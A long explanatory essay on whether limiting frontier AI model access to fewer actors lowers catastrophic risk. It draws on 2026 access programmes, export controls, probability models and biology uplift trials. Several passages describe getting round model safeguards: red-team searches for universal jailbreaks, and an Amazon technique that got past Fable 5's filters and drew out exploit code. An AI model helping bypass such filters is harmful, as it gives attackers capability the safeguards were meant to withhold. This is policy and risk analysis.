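# Does restricting frontier AI models to fewer actors reduce catastrophic risk?

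## What is access to a frontier model, and who has it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build some of the best known. These models can write and repair software, find security flaws in other people's software and work through long research problems with little supervision. The companies normally sell access to anyone who will pay, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept some of their strongest models for small groups of approved users, at first by Anthropic's own choice and later at the US government's order or request. The reasoning is that fewer people could then use the models to cause a disaster.

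Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting damage to vital systems such as power or banking, or an illegitimate seizure of power. AI could cause such harm in four ways. The most familiar is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses a model to attack a power grid, for example, or design a pathogen. In an accident, the harm is unintended, as when an operator trusts a model's faulty change to a control system and the system fails. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In a seizure of power, a company's leadership or a faction in a government uses obedient models to take over a state. Limiting the number of users is less suited to preventing loss of control or a seizure of power, because either could begin inside one company with its own model.

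An actor is a person, organisation or state that can decide for itself how to use a model. A bank whose twenty analysts all use a model as instructed is one actor, but an analyst who secretly uses it for something else is a second actor.

### Four levels of access

The weights of a model are the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and everyone else sends requests to the developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. There are roughly four levels of access between typing a question into a website and holding the weights.

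Most people can use only the public version of a frontier model, which has safeguards. In Claude Fable 5, for example, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, separate AI systems called classifiers scan each exchange for signs of misuse. If a request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic made the classifiers broad and accepted that they would also catch harmless requests. They were triggered, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions.

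At the next level, the company switches off some of the filters for users it has approved, an arrangement called a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos 5, launched on the same day, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. The barrier between the public and approved users is therefore software around one set of weights, and people can try to get past it with tricks called jailbreaks. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

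Access can also be partial. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a finished item, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot instruct the model to write an attack. By the definition above, such a customer is barely an actor, because someone else has already decided what the model will do.

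The next level of access is internal use. A developer's own staff can work with models that no customer has, under whatever safeguards the company chooses. For example, on 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public learned of the weaknesses.

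Having the weights gives the most freedom. The holder can retrain the model to remove its refusals, run it without any filter and keep no record of what it does. The developer cannot switch the model off or get the weights back once they have leaked. In 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case, and someone leaked the weights online within about a week of the first requests. Brammer (2023) describes the leak in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

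Brammer drew a finer scale, with seven levels running from a fully closed model (0), through a published paper and two kinds of online interface, to three grades of download, the last of them fully open (6). She concluded from a survey, interviews and the judgement of a working group that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens. This is informed opinion, not a measurement. Her scale sorts access by what a user can technically do with a model, while the schemes of 2026 mostly sort it by who the user is. Under these schemes, a member of the public and a vetted security engineer may send the same request to the same weights through the same kind of interface, and only the engineer gets the full answer.

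### Fewer users, fewer holders, fewer developers

People who argue for "fewer actors" can mean different things. They may want fewer users of a given model. They may want fewer holders of its weights, which in practice means keeping the weights unpublished and guarding them against theft. Or they may want fewer developers able to train such a model, which would require something like a licensing law or control over the chip supply.

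A measure can reduce one of these numbers without changing the others. When Anthropic withholds a model from the public, fewer people can use it, but the weights stay where they were and rival companies can train a similar model as easily as before. The filter against distillation is a small exception. Anthropic justifies it by the danger that competitors could copy near-frontier abilities and release them without safeguards, so its purpose is to limit the number of developers.

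Nearly everything that companies and officials did in 2026 concerned users.

### How access narrowed in 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners with access: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The partners were to scan and repair their own systems before attackers obtained comparable models.

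On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which made the group about four times as large. The partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many of the new members work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could bring catastrophe if successfully attacked, and it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so its two announcements had identified eleven of about 200 members.

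On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Only a week later, on 9 June, it judged that its own safeguards were ready and introduced the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Existing Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on.

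The public version was available for three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access too, including the defenders Glasswing existed to serve.

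The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disputed the significance of these findings. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief and an outside expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also saw no factual basis for the government's action, and said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry did.

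The government restored access in stages, starting with the more dangerous version. On 26 June it let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5, the version with filters, stayed unavailable to everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day, nineteen days after it was withdrawn. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless coding work than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), a DW report that draws on news agencies, lists Anthropic's commitments in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose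 the controls. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. If they act on that, restricting access will have increased the number of developers.

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same thing. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the strongest, to a small group of partners and shared the list of participants with officials. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this to become the normal procedure, because it keeps good tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number of approved customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named. Representative Lori Trahan objected that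 appointees were choosing the customers company by company with no law authorizing it. On 9 July, thirteen days after the limited release, OpenAI opened the models to the public with the administration's approval, Quartz (2026) reported.

The federal framework for reviewing models was supposed to be voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June invited developers to let federal agencies examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials began deciding who could have GPT-5.6 before they had finished working out the framework's details.

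### Who can use the strongest models in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November, is the public version of Anthropic's strongest released model, and anyone can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that, as in June, the company offers one underlying model in two versions, one with strong filters for the public and one for organisations that apply and pass a check. The public version doesn't help with advanced cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic sees most of the danger of misuse. Outside those subjects, the two versions are practically the same. On a test of scientific research tasks reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%.

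The approved group is now much wider than the fifty organisations of April. Life scientists have a verification programme of their own. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three tiers since October:

| Tier | Who may apply | Approved users | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
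| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Up to 25 | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

An independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply for the lowest tier with a passport or other photo identity document and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier, for which Anthropic and the US government jointly examine each application in depth. The caps apply to users within an organisation, and Anthropic states no cap on the number of organisations, so the total number of users could grow a good deal without any change in the rules. The company wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.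 Restriction on that scale would be more like licensing a trade than limiting access to a few partners.

While Anthropic limited Mythos to a few companies, OpenAI opened a model adapted for cyber defence to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. But in June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that completely unrestricted use was open only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

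The developers' own staff, who can use unreleased models, and anyone who can reach the weights have more access than all these users. Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which presumably puts copies of the weights on machines it does not own. No access list applies to open-weight models. They are weaker than the best closed models, but not always by enough to matter. When Anthropic checked the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was among the models that reproduced Fable 5's findings.

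Restricting who can use Mythos can keep a criminal away from it, but he may still be able to download another model. It also doesn't stop an employee who has access to an unreleased model. Guarding the weights more closely, or having fewer developers, would close some of those gaps but would mean relying more heavily on the remaining developers. Each kind of restriction might lower the total risk of catastrophe, or it might only move the risk somewhere else.

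## Why would more actors mean more risk?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the usual argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and so far few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a good career and a lot to lose. A powerful model could give a disturbed loner the same ability, and its millions of users may include many such people. Amodei writes that the motive "only has to materialize once", even if it is extremely rare.

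Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection, which is that an attack can be possible without anyone wanting to carry it out, and a project that takes months may need more patience than most lone attackers have. He would bet against biological attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. So the argument depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each of them is to do it, and nobody has a good estimate of that likelihood.

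### Counting independent actors

Suppose that N actors have access to a model, and that each has the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that a particular actor causes none is 1 − p. The chance that all N of them cause none is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1% with ten actors, 9.5% with a hundred, and 63% with a thousand. With 10,000, a catastrophe is almost certain.

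While N × p is well below one, the risk is roughly N × p, so halving the number of actors roughly halves the risk. Once N × p is large, halving does very little, so a mild restriction is nearly useless against a danger that is already widespread. In the example, going from 10,000 actors to 5,000 lowers the risk from 99.995% to 99.3%, and getting it below 5% requires cutting the number to about 50.

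*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) applies the formula to real laboratories. US records covering 2,044 laboratory-years from 2004 to 2010 contained four infections of laboratory workers that had gone undetected or unreported, which makes p about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have an 18% chance of at least one escape. But an official risk assessment for a planned federal facility in Kansas implied a yearly p of 2.4%, which raises the chance to 91%. Closing five of the ten laboratories would reduce the risk from 18% to about 10% in the first case and from 91% to 70% in the second.

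Lowering p can also reduce risk, even if N stays the same. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the original strain of Covid-19. Without routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of 50 or more people in 42% of runs. Weekly testing reduced this to 20% if the tests were fairly accurate and isolation was quick, and to 30% if not. The larger reduction is about what closing half the laboratories would achieve. For AI models, the equivalent of weekly testing is monitoring users and filtering their requests instead of denying them access.

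### How much time a smaller number buys

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) extended the calculation over many years. Sotos suggested that we see no signs of alien civilisations because they destroy themselves once enough individuals have the means. In his model, each of E actors is able to end civilisation and has a yearly probability P of doing so. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E×y). Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(E × P) years for small P.

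To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for people who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Nearly 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers. He treated these people as a pool of skill that some future discovery could make dangerous, but did not think that all of them could end civilisation today.

P is a guess. If it is one in a million, median survival is about 4 years with 180,000 actors and 77 years with 9,000. In this model, cutting the number of actors by a factor of twenty makes median survival twenty times as long whatever P is, so the ratio is much more trustworthy than either number of years.

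With 9,000 actors, the risk reaches 5% in less than six years. The 77-year figure assumes that the number of actors, E, stays constant. By Sotos's formula for a growing E, growth of 2% a year shortens the 77 years to about 47, and growth of 20% a year, which is not fast for access to an AI model, shortens them to 14. In this model, catastrophe eventually occurs even if E is constant, so a restriction can only delay it. Avoiding it requires defences that reduce E. Sotos counts only actors whose attack would succeed, so a vaccine or software repair that stops an attack removes everyone who relied on that attack.

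He also assumes that the technology never fails once someone uses it and that nobody learns from near misses. Both assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic.

### When everyone means well

More actors can mean more risk even if all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider actors who all want the common good and disagree only about whether some act would serve it. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more likely that actor is to be badly wrong. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

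In their model, an act has a true value, which may be negative. Each actor sees that value plus a random error of his own, and acts if the sum is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation one. Take an act with a true value of −1. An actor takes it by mistake only if his error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 50%, and with five it is 58%. The same calculation works for worse acts and for good ones:

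| Number of actors | Harmful act (value −1) | Very harmful act (value −3) | Helpful act (value +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 84% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 74% | Almost certain |

A few well-meaning actors will therefore often do something mildly harmful but hardly ever something terrible. Terrible actions stop being rare only when there are many actors or when their errors are much larger than the model assumes.

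Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the scientists who made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory are a more recent example. With frontier models, the obvious candidate is a developer who publishes a model's weights because he believes openness does more good than harm.

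More actors also make it more likely that somebody does something helpful, such as giving a warning, as the last column of the table shows. The gain is largest when each person is unlikely to act. If each user has a 5% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 23% with five users and 99% with a hundred. Restricting access to a model therefore reduces the number of people who could report its flaws as well as the number who could misuse it.

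Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favor people who acted alone. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, goes further and argues that dissenters already face loyalty, habit and punishment, and that one more reason to conform would slow progress in most fields. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that people there widely understand the danger, so well-meaning mavericks are a minor part of the problem. That seems plausible for a pathogen recipe but less so for model weights, because informed people who want the same outcome still disagree about whether publishing them does harm.

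A more technical reply is that rational actors who know about the curse will hold back. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else has acted, and in that case all the others must have seen reasons against acting. So he should act only if his own estimate of the act's value is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for acts whose true values follow a bell curve centered on zero. It is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. If four actors use the threshold of 1, the chance that any of them takes the harmful act in the table falls from 50% to 9%, but the chance that any of them takes the helpful act also falls, to 94%.

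They can do this without talking to each other. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if the actors have the same goals and the same kind of evidence, the best rule they could all follow is also stable, meaning that none could improve the outcome by departing from it alone. But real developers have different goals, and some earn money by going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can do the necessary reasoning, and put more hope in laws, customs and votes.

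In this model, five actors who decide by majority vote are safer than one actor alone, which counts against the idea that fewer is safer. A single actor takes the harmful act 16% of the time. If five actors decide separately, at least one of them takes it 58% of the time. If the five follow a majority vote, the figure falls to 3%, because three of them would have to make the same mistake. The risk rises with the number of actors who can act without anyone else's consent, and a government can reduce that number without taking the AI model away from anybody.

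Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that society already limits the curse in most areas. For example, a chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does no harm, because the drug must go through years of trials before it reaches patients. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most where such protections are missing, as with very rare but extreme harms, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three.

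### Where the formula goes wrong

The basic formula holds if the actors are independent, equally dangerous, unaffected by the restriction and capable of the same amount of harm. People who use AI models don't quite meet any of these conditions.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could justify the safety of AI systems, calls it naive for groups of AI systems, because developers who see one attempt fail will react before the next. It may be naive for human attackers for the same reason. If attempts come one after another, each has a 10% chance of success, and the first failure leads to countermeasures that stop all the others, then the total risk can't exceed 10%, however many would-be attackers there are. But this works only if somebody sees the failure. A company that runs a closed model can see failed attempts in its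 logs, ban the user and repair the filter, while someone who runs downloaded weights at home can fail many times in private.

Actors can also fail together. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, it is no more likely to have a hidden defect than if only one hospital used it, but a defect would do much more harm. Having fewer users would reduce that harm.

Giving everyone the same p is even less realistic. *The 1 % of the population* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) followed 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. By the end of 2004, about 96% of them had no conviction for a violent crime, and 1% accounted for 63% of all such convictions. The study covers ordinary violence rather than catastrophes, but there's little reason to expect the inclination to mass murder to be spread more evenly.

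When a few actors carry most of the risk, the effect of a restriction depends much more on who loses access than on how many do. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actors carry 90% of the risk. If a company removes 5,000 of the other 9,990, it removes about 5% of the risk. If it removes 5,000 actors at random, it will on average remove five of the dangerous ten and half of the risk. Removing only those ten would eliminate 90% of the risk, but the company would have to identify them first. Falk and colleagues could identify the dangerous 1% only because those people had been convicted at least three times, whereas someone planning a catastrophe may have no record at all.

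*Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's term "the apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. If everyone has access, some of these actors will too. But the people who keep access under a restriction aren't a random sample. *What is malevolence*, another post on that forum, argues that malevolent people are plausibly more driven than others to get power and better at getting it, and may be more likely to keep it. If so, a list of approved organisations would keep out a disturbed loner but could still include a ruthless executive.

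Sotos writes that if P varies around some average, survival is always shorter than his formula predicts. "Always" is too strong, but the claim is right if P varies between actors. If one actor is certain to press the button and the rest never would, civilisation doesn't last the year, however low the average is. When every actor's P is small, the effect is tiny. With 10,000 actors and an average P of one in a million, median survival is 69 years. If ten of those actors carry 90% of the risk, the median shortens by about ten days.

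The claim is wrong if all actors have the same P and we are unsure what it is. If P in the earlier example of 9,000 actors is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the median rises from 77 to about 129 years. Civilisation lasts so long when P is low that this more than makes up for the cases where P is high. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same mathematics in psychology. It explains that if the true rate of loss is uncertain, the value of a future reward declines along a hyperbola, which flattens out more than the exponential curve of a known rate.

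We are plainly in the second situation as well as the first. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, reports two very different estimates from the same data on laboratory accidents. One put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year. The other, by a scientist who allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, put it at one pandemic every 33 billion years. For catastrophes caused with AI models, we don't even have shared accident data. Given this uncertainty, nobody should treat the 4 years or the 77 years as a forecast. The uncertainty doesn't make the next few years any safer, though, because over a short period the risk depends almost entirely on the average P.

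The third condition is that the restriction reduces p to zero for the people it excludes and doesn't change it for anyone else. In practice, excluded people still have the public version of the model, open-weight models and the internet, so they lose only their uplift, the extra ability that the restricted model would have given them. The restriction may also change p for those who keep access. Their misuse may be harder to notice if few outsiders understand the model. Developers may take more or fewer precautions depending on how many rivals they are racing. But a small group is easier to supervise, and a company can require two people to act together to do anything dangerous.

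Finally, the formula counts every catastrophe equally, even though they differ in size. Amodei writes at length about the disturbed loner but thinks we should probably worry substantially more about large, established actors who use AI to seize power. The head of a company or a security agency could have thousands of unfiltered copies of the model and a staff to carry out the plan, while a lone user of a public service has one filtered account. The chance that such a leader would try may be much smaller than the chance that any of a million strangers would, but the expected harm may still be larger.

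### A break-even condition

We can combine these objections in one calculation using expected harm, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. We devised this test for this question, and it is not a published result. For rare events, total expected harm is close to the number of actors multiplied by the average expected harm per actor. A restriction that cuts the number of actors from N to n therefore lowers total expected harm only if the average per remaining actor rises by less than a factor of N/n.

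If the number of actors falls from 180,000 to 9,000, the average risk per actor can rise by up to a factor of 20 before the restriction does more harm than good. But part of that rise can happen without anyone becoming more dangerous. In the earlier example, a company removed 5,000 harmless actors out of 10,000. The average for the rest rose by a factor of 1.9 because the ten dangerous actors were still there. The break-even factor was 2, so the restriction reduced risk only slightly.

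The condition also assumes that excluded actors become harmless. If they can still do half as much harm as before by using other tools, then in the cut from 180,000 actors to 9,000, the factor by which the remaining actors can become more dangerous without raising total risk drops from 20 to 10.5. If they can still do 90% as much harm, it drops to 2.9. So a restriction that excludes nearly everyone can still fail to reduce risk if the excluded actors lose little of their ability to do harm and the remaining actors become three times as dangerous.

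Each of these terms can be tested against evidence, some more precisely than others. Trials that compare people with and without a model, and records of real attacks, help show how much less dangerous excluded actors are without the model. How long they go without an equivalent depends on how soon open-weight models and rival developers catch up. The US rules on dangerous pathogens show whether an approval system removes risky actors or mostly harmless ones, and the confinement of smallpox to two laboratories shows what can still go wrong when n is only two. The best evidence on the probability that a trusted insider does harm comes from programmes that screen people who handle nuclear weapons and pathogens. The possible rise in harm per remaining actor is the hardest term to measure, because it depends on which faults outside testers would have found and on what a few developers and officials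 would do with models that nobody else has.

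## Does model access make attackers more dangerous?

Taking a model away from someone lowers risk only if the model would have made that person more dangerous. If someone couldn't build a weapon before using the model and still can't afterward, they have gained no meaningful uplift (extra ability), even if the model answered many of their questions.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that from tools and information already available. It depends on uplift, how many people would attempt an attack, what defences they would face and what else they could use. In 2023 the alternative to a frontier model was mostly a search engine. In December 2026, if Anthropic refuses an applicant access to Mythos 5.2, the applicant can still use the public Fable 5.2 or download an open-weight model such as Kimi. A restricted model can therefore be far more dangerous than a search engine but add little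 to what the rejected applicant already has.

Marginal risk helps to decide whether to restrict a particular model, but it is a poor guide to how much danger has built up over successive releases. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, every release looks nearly harmless, yet after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was.

### The dispute over open models

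The idea became prominent in a debate about whether developers should publish their models' weights. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023) accepted that openness had served software well, because outsiders find and repair faults. But they expected some models in the near future to be dangerous enough for the risks of openness to outweigh its benefits, and developers cannot recall weights once they have published them. They advised developers to withhold the weights of such models, at least at first, and to seek the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release and special access for researchers.

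In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked anyone who claims that publishing weights is dangerous to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then show how much risk an open model adds. Most of the misuse studies they examined hadn't done this. They concluded that the research was insufficient to tell whether this marginal risk was large or small.

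*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it and be ready to act. Two years later, the Commerce Department removed two closed models from the market in one afternoon.

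All three could have agreed on the facts of 2024, but they differed on what to do while evidence was missing. Waiting for evidence is sensible if signs of danger appear before a model is irreversibly released, and Seger and colleagues doubted that they would. The early trials may be weak evidence, but they favoured the sceptics. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that OpenAI tested 100 people on planning a biological threat and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over the internet alone. An exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

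Models have improved greatly since then, and developers have become less reassuring about them. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In OpenAI's pre-release tests of practical biology knowledge, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

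This weakens the case for openness that rested on comparing models with a search engine. But Kapoor and colleagues' question about what a model adds to existing tools now also counts against some restrictions. Those tools include strong open-weight models, so anyone who wants to withhold Mythos has to show that it adds something beyond them.

### What the biology trials found

By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. Written tests don't measure whether a beginner could turn that knowledge into laboratory work.

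*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

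Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The model group usually did somewhat better on individual tasks. For example, 69% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean the model lowers the chance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

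Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Its results still make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a huge effect on novices. Whether that holds for later models depends on why people failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that comes only with practice and that no text can supply, or the models may have given them bad advice.

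Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to explain the lack of uplift. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, a purely computational step, and then join them by hand. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people began the final hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. Measured against all 56, the success rate was 21%, which had made poor manual skill seem to be the main obstacle.

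Models often recommended the wrong pieces, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect new trials to find more uplift, which seems likely. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because the people who chose the wrong pieces might also have been less skilled at the physical lab work. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

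The gains are already large on work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. (Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which is more worrying because it means a trial of people with chatbots may understate what someone can achieve by handing the whole task to an AI agent.

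In Amazon's trial, which covered more kinds of weapon, 527 non-experts played attackers planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In the first three scenarios, the attacker was a lone man with $7,500. Some participants planned with an unreleased Amazon model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some used a search engine on the first day and improved their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools each participant had used. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans made with the model from the start and in plans improved with it later.

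Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least effect of the four. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have happened. Amazon also tested its own model and chose the threshold, although the threshold is published and others can apply it.

In the previous section's break-even test, cutting the number of actors from 180,000 to 9,000 allowed those who remained to become up to 20 times as dangerous without raising total risk, provided that the others became harmless. But if a model only multiplies a person's chance of success by 1.4, someone without it is still about 70% as dangerous, and the break-even multiple falls from 20 to 6.4. With an uplift of 4.16, the multiple is 15.4. The trials compared AI with no AI, whereas someone off the approved list today still has weaker or filtered AI. That person therefore loses less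 uplift than was measured in the trials, and none of them measured this smaller loss.

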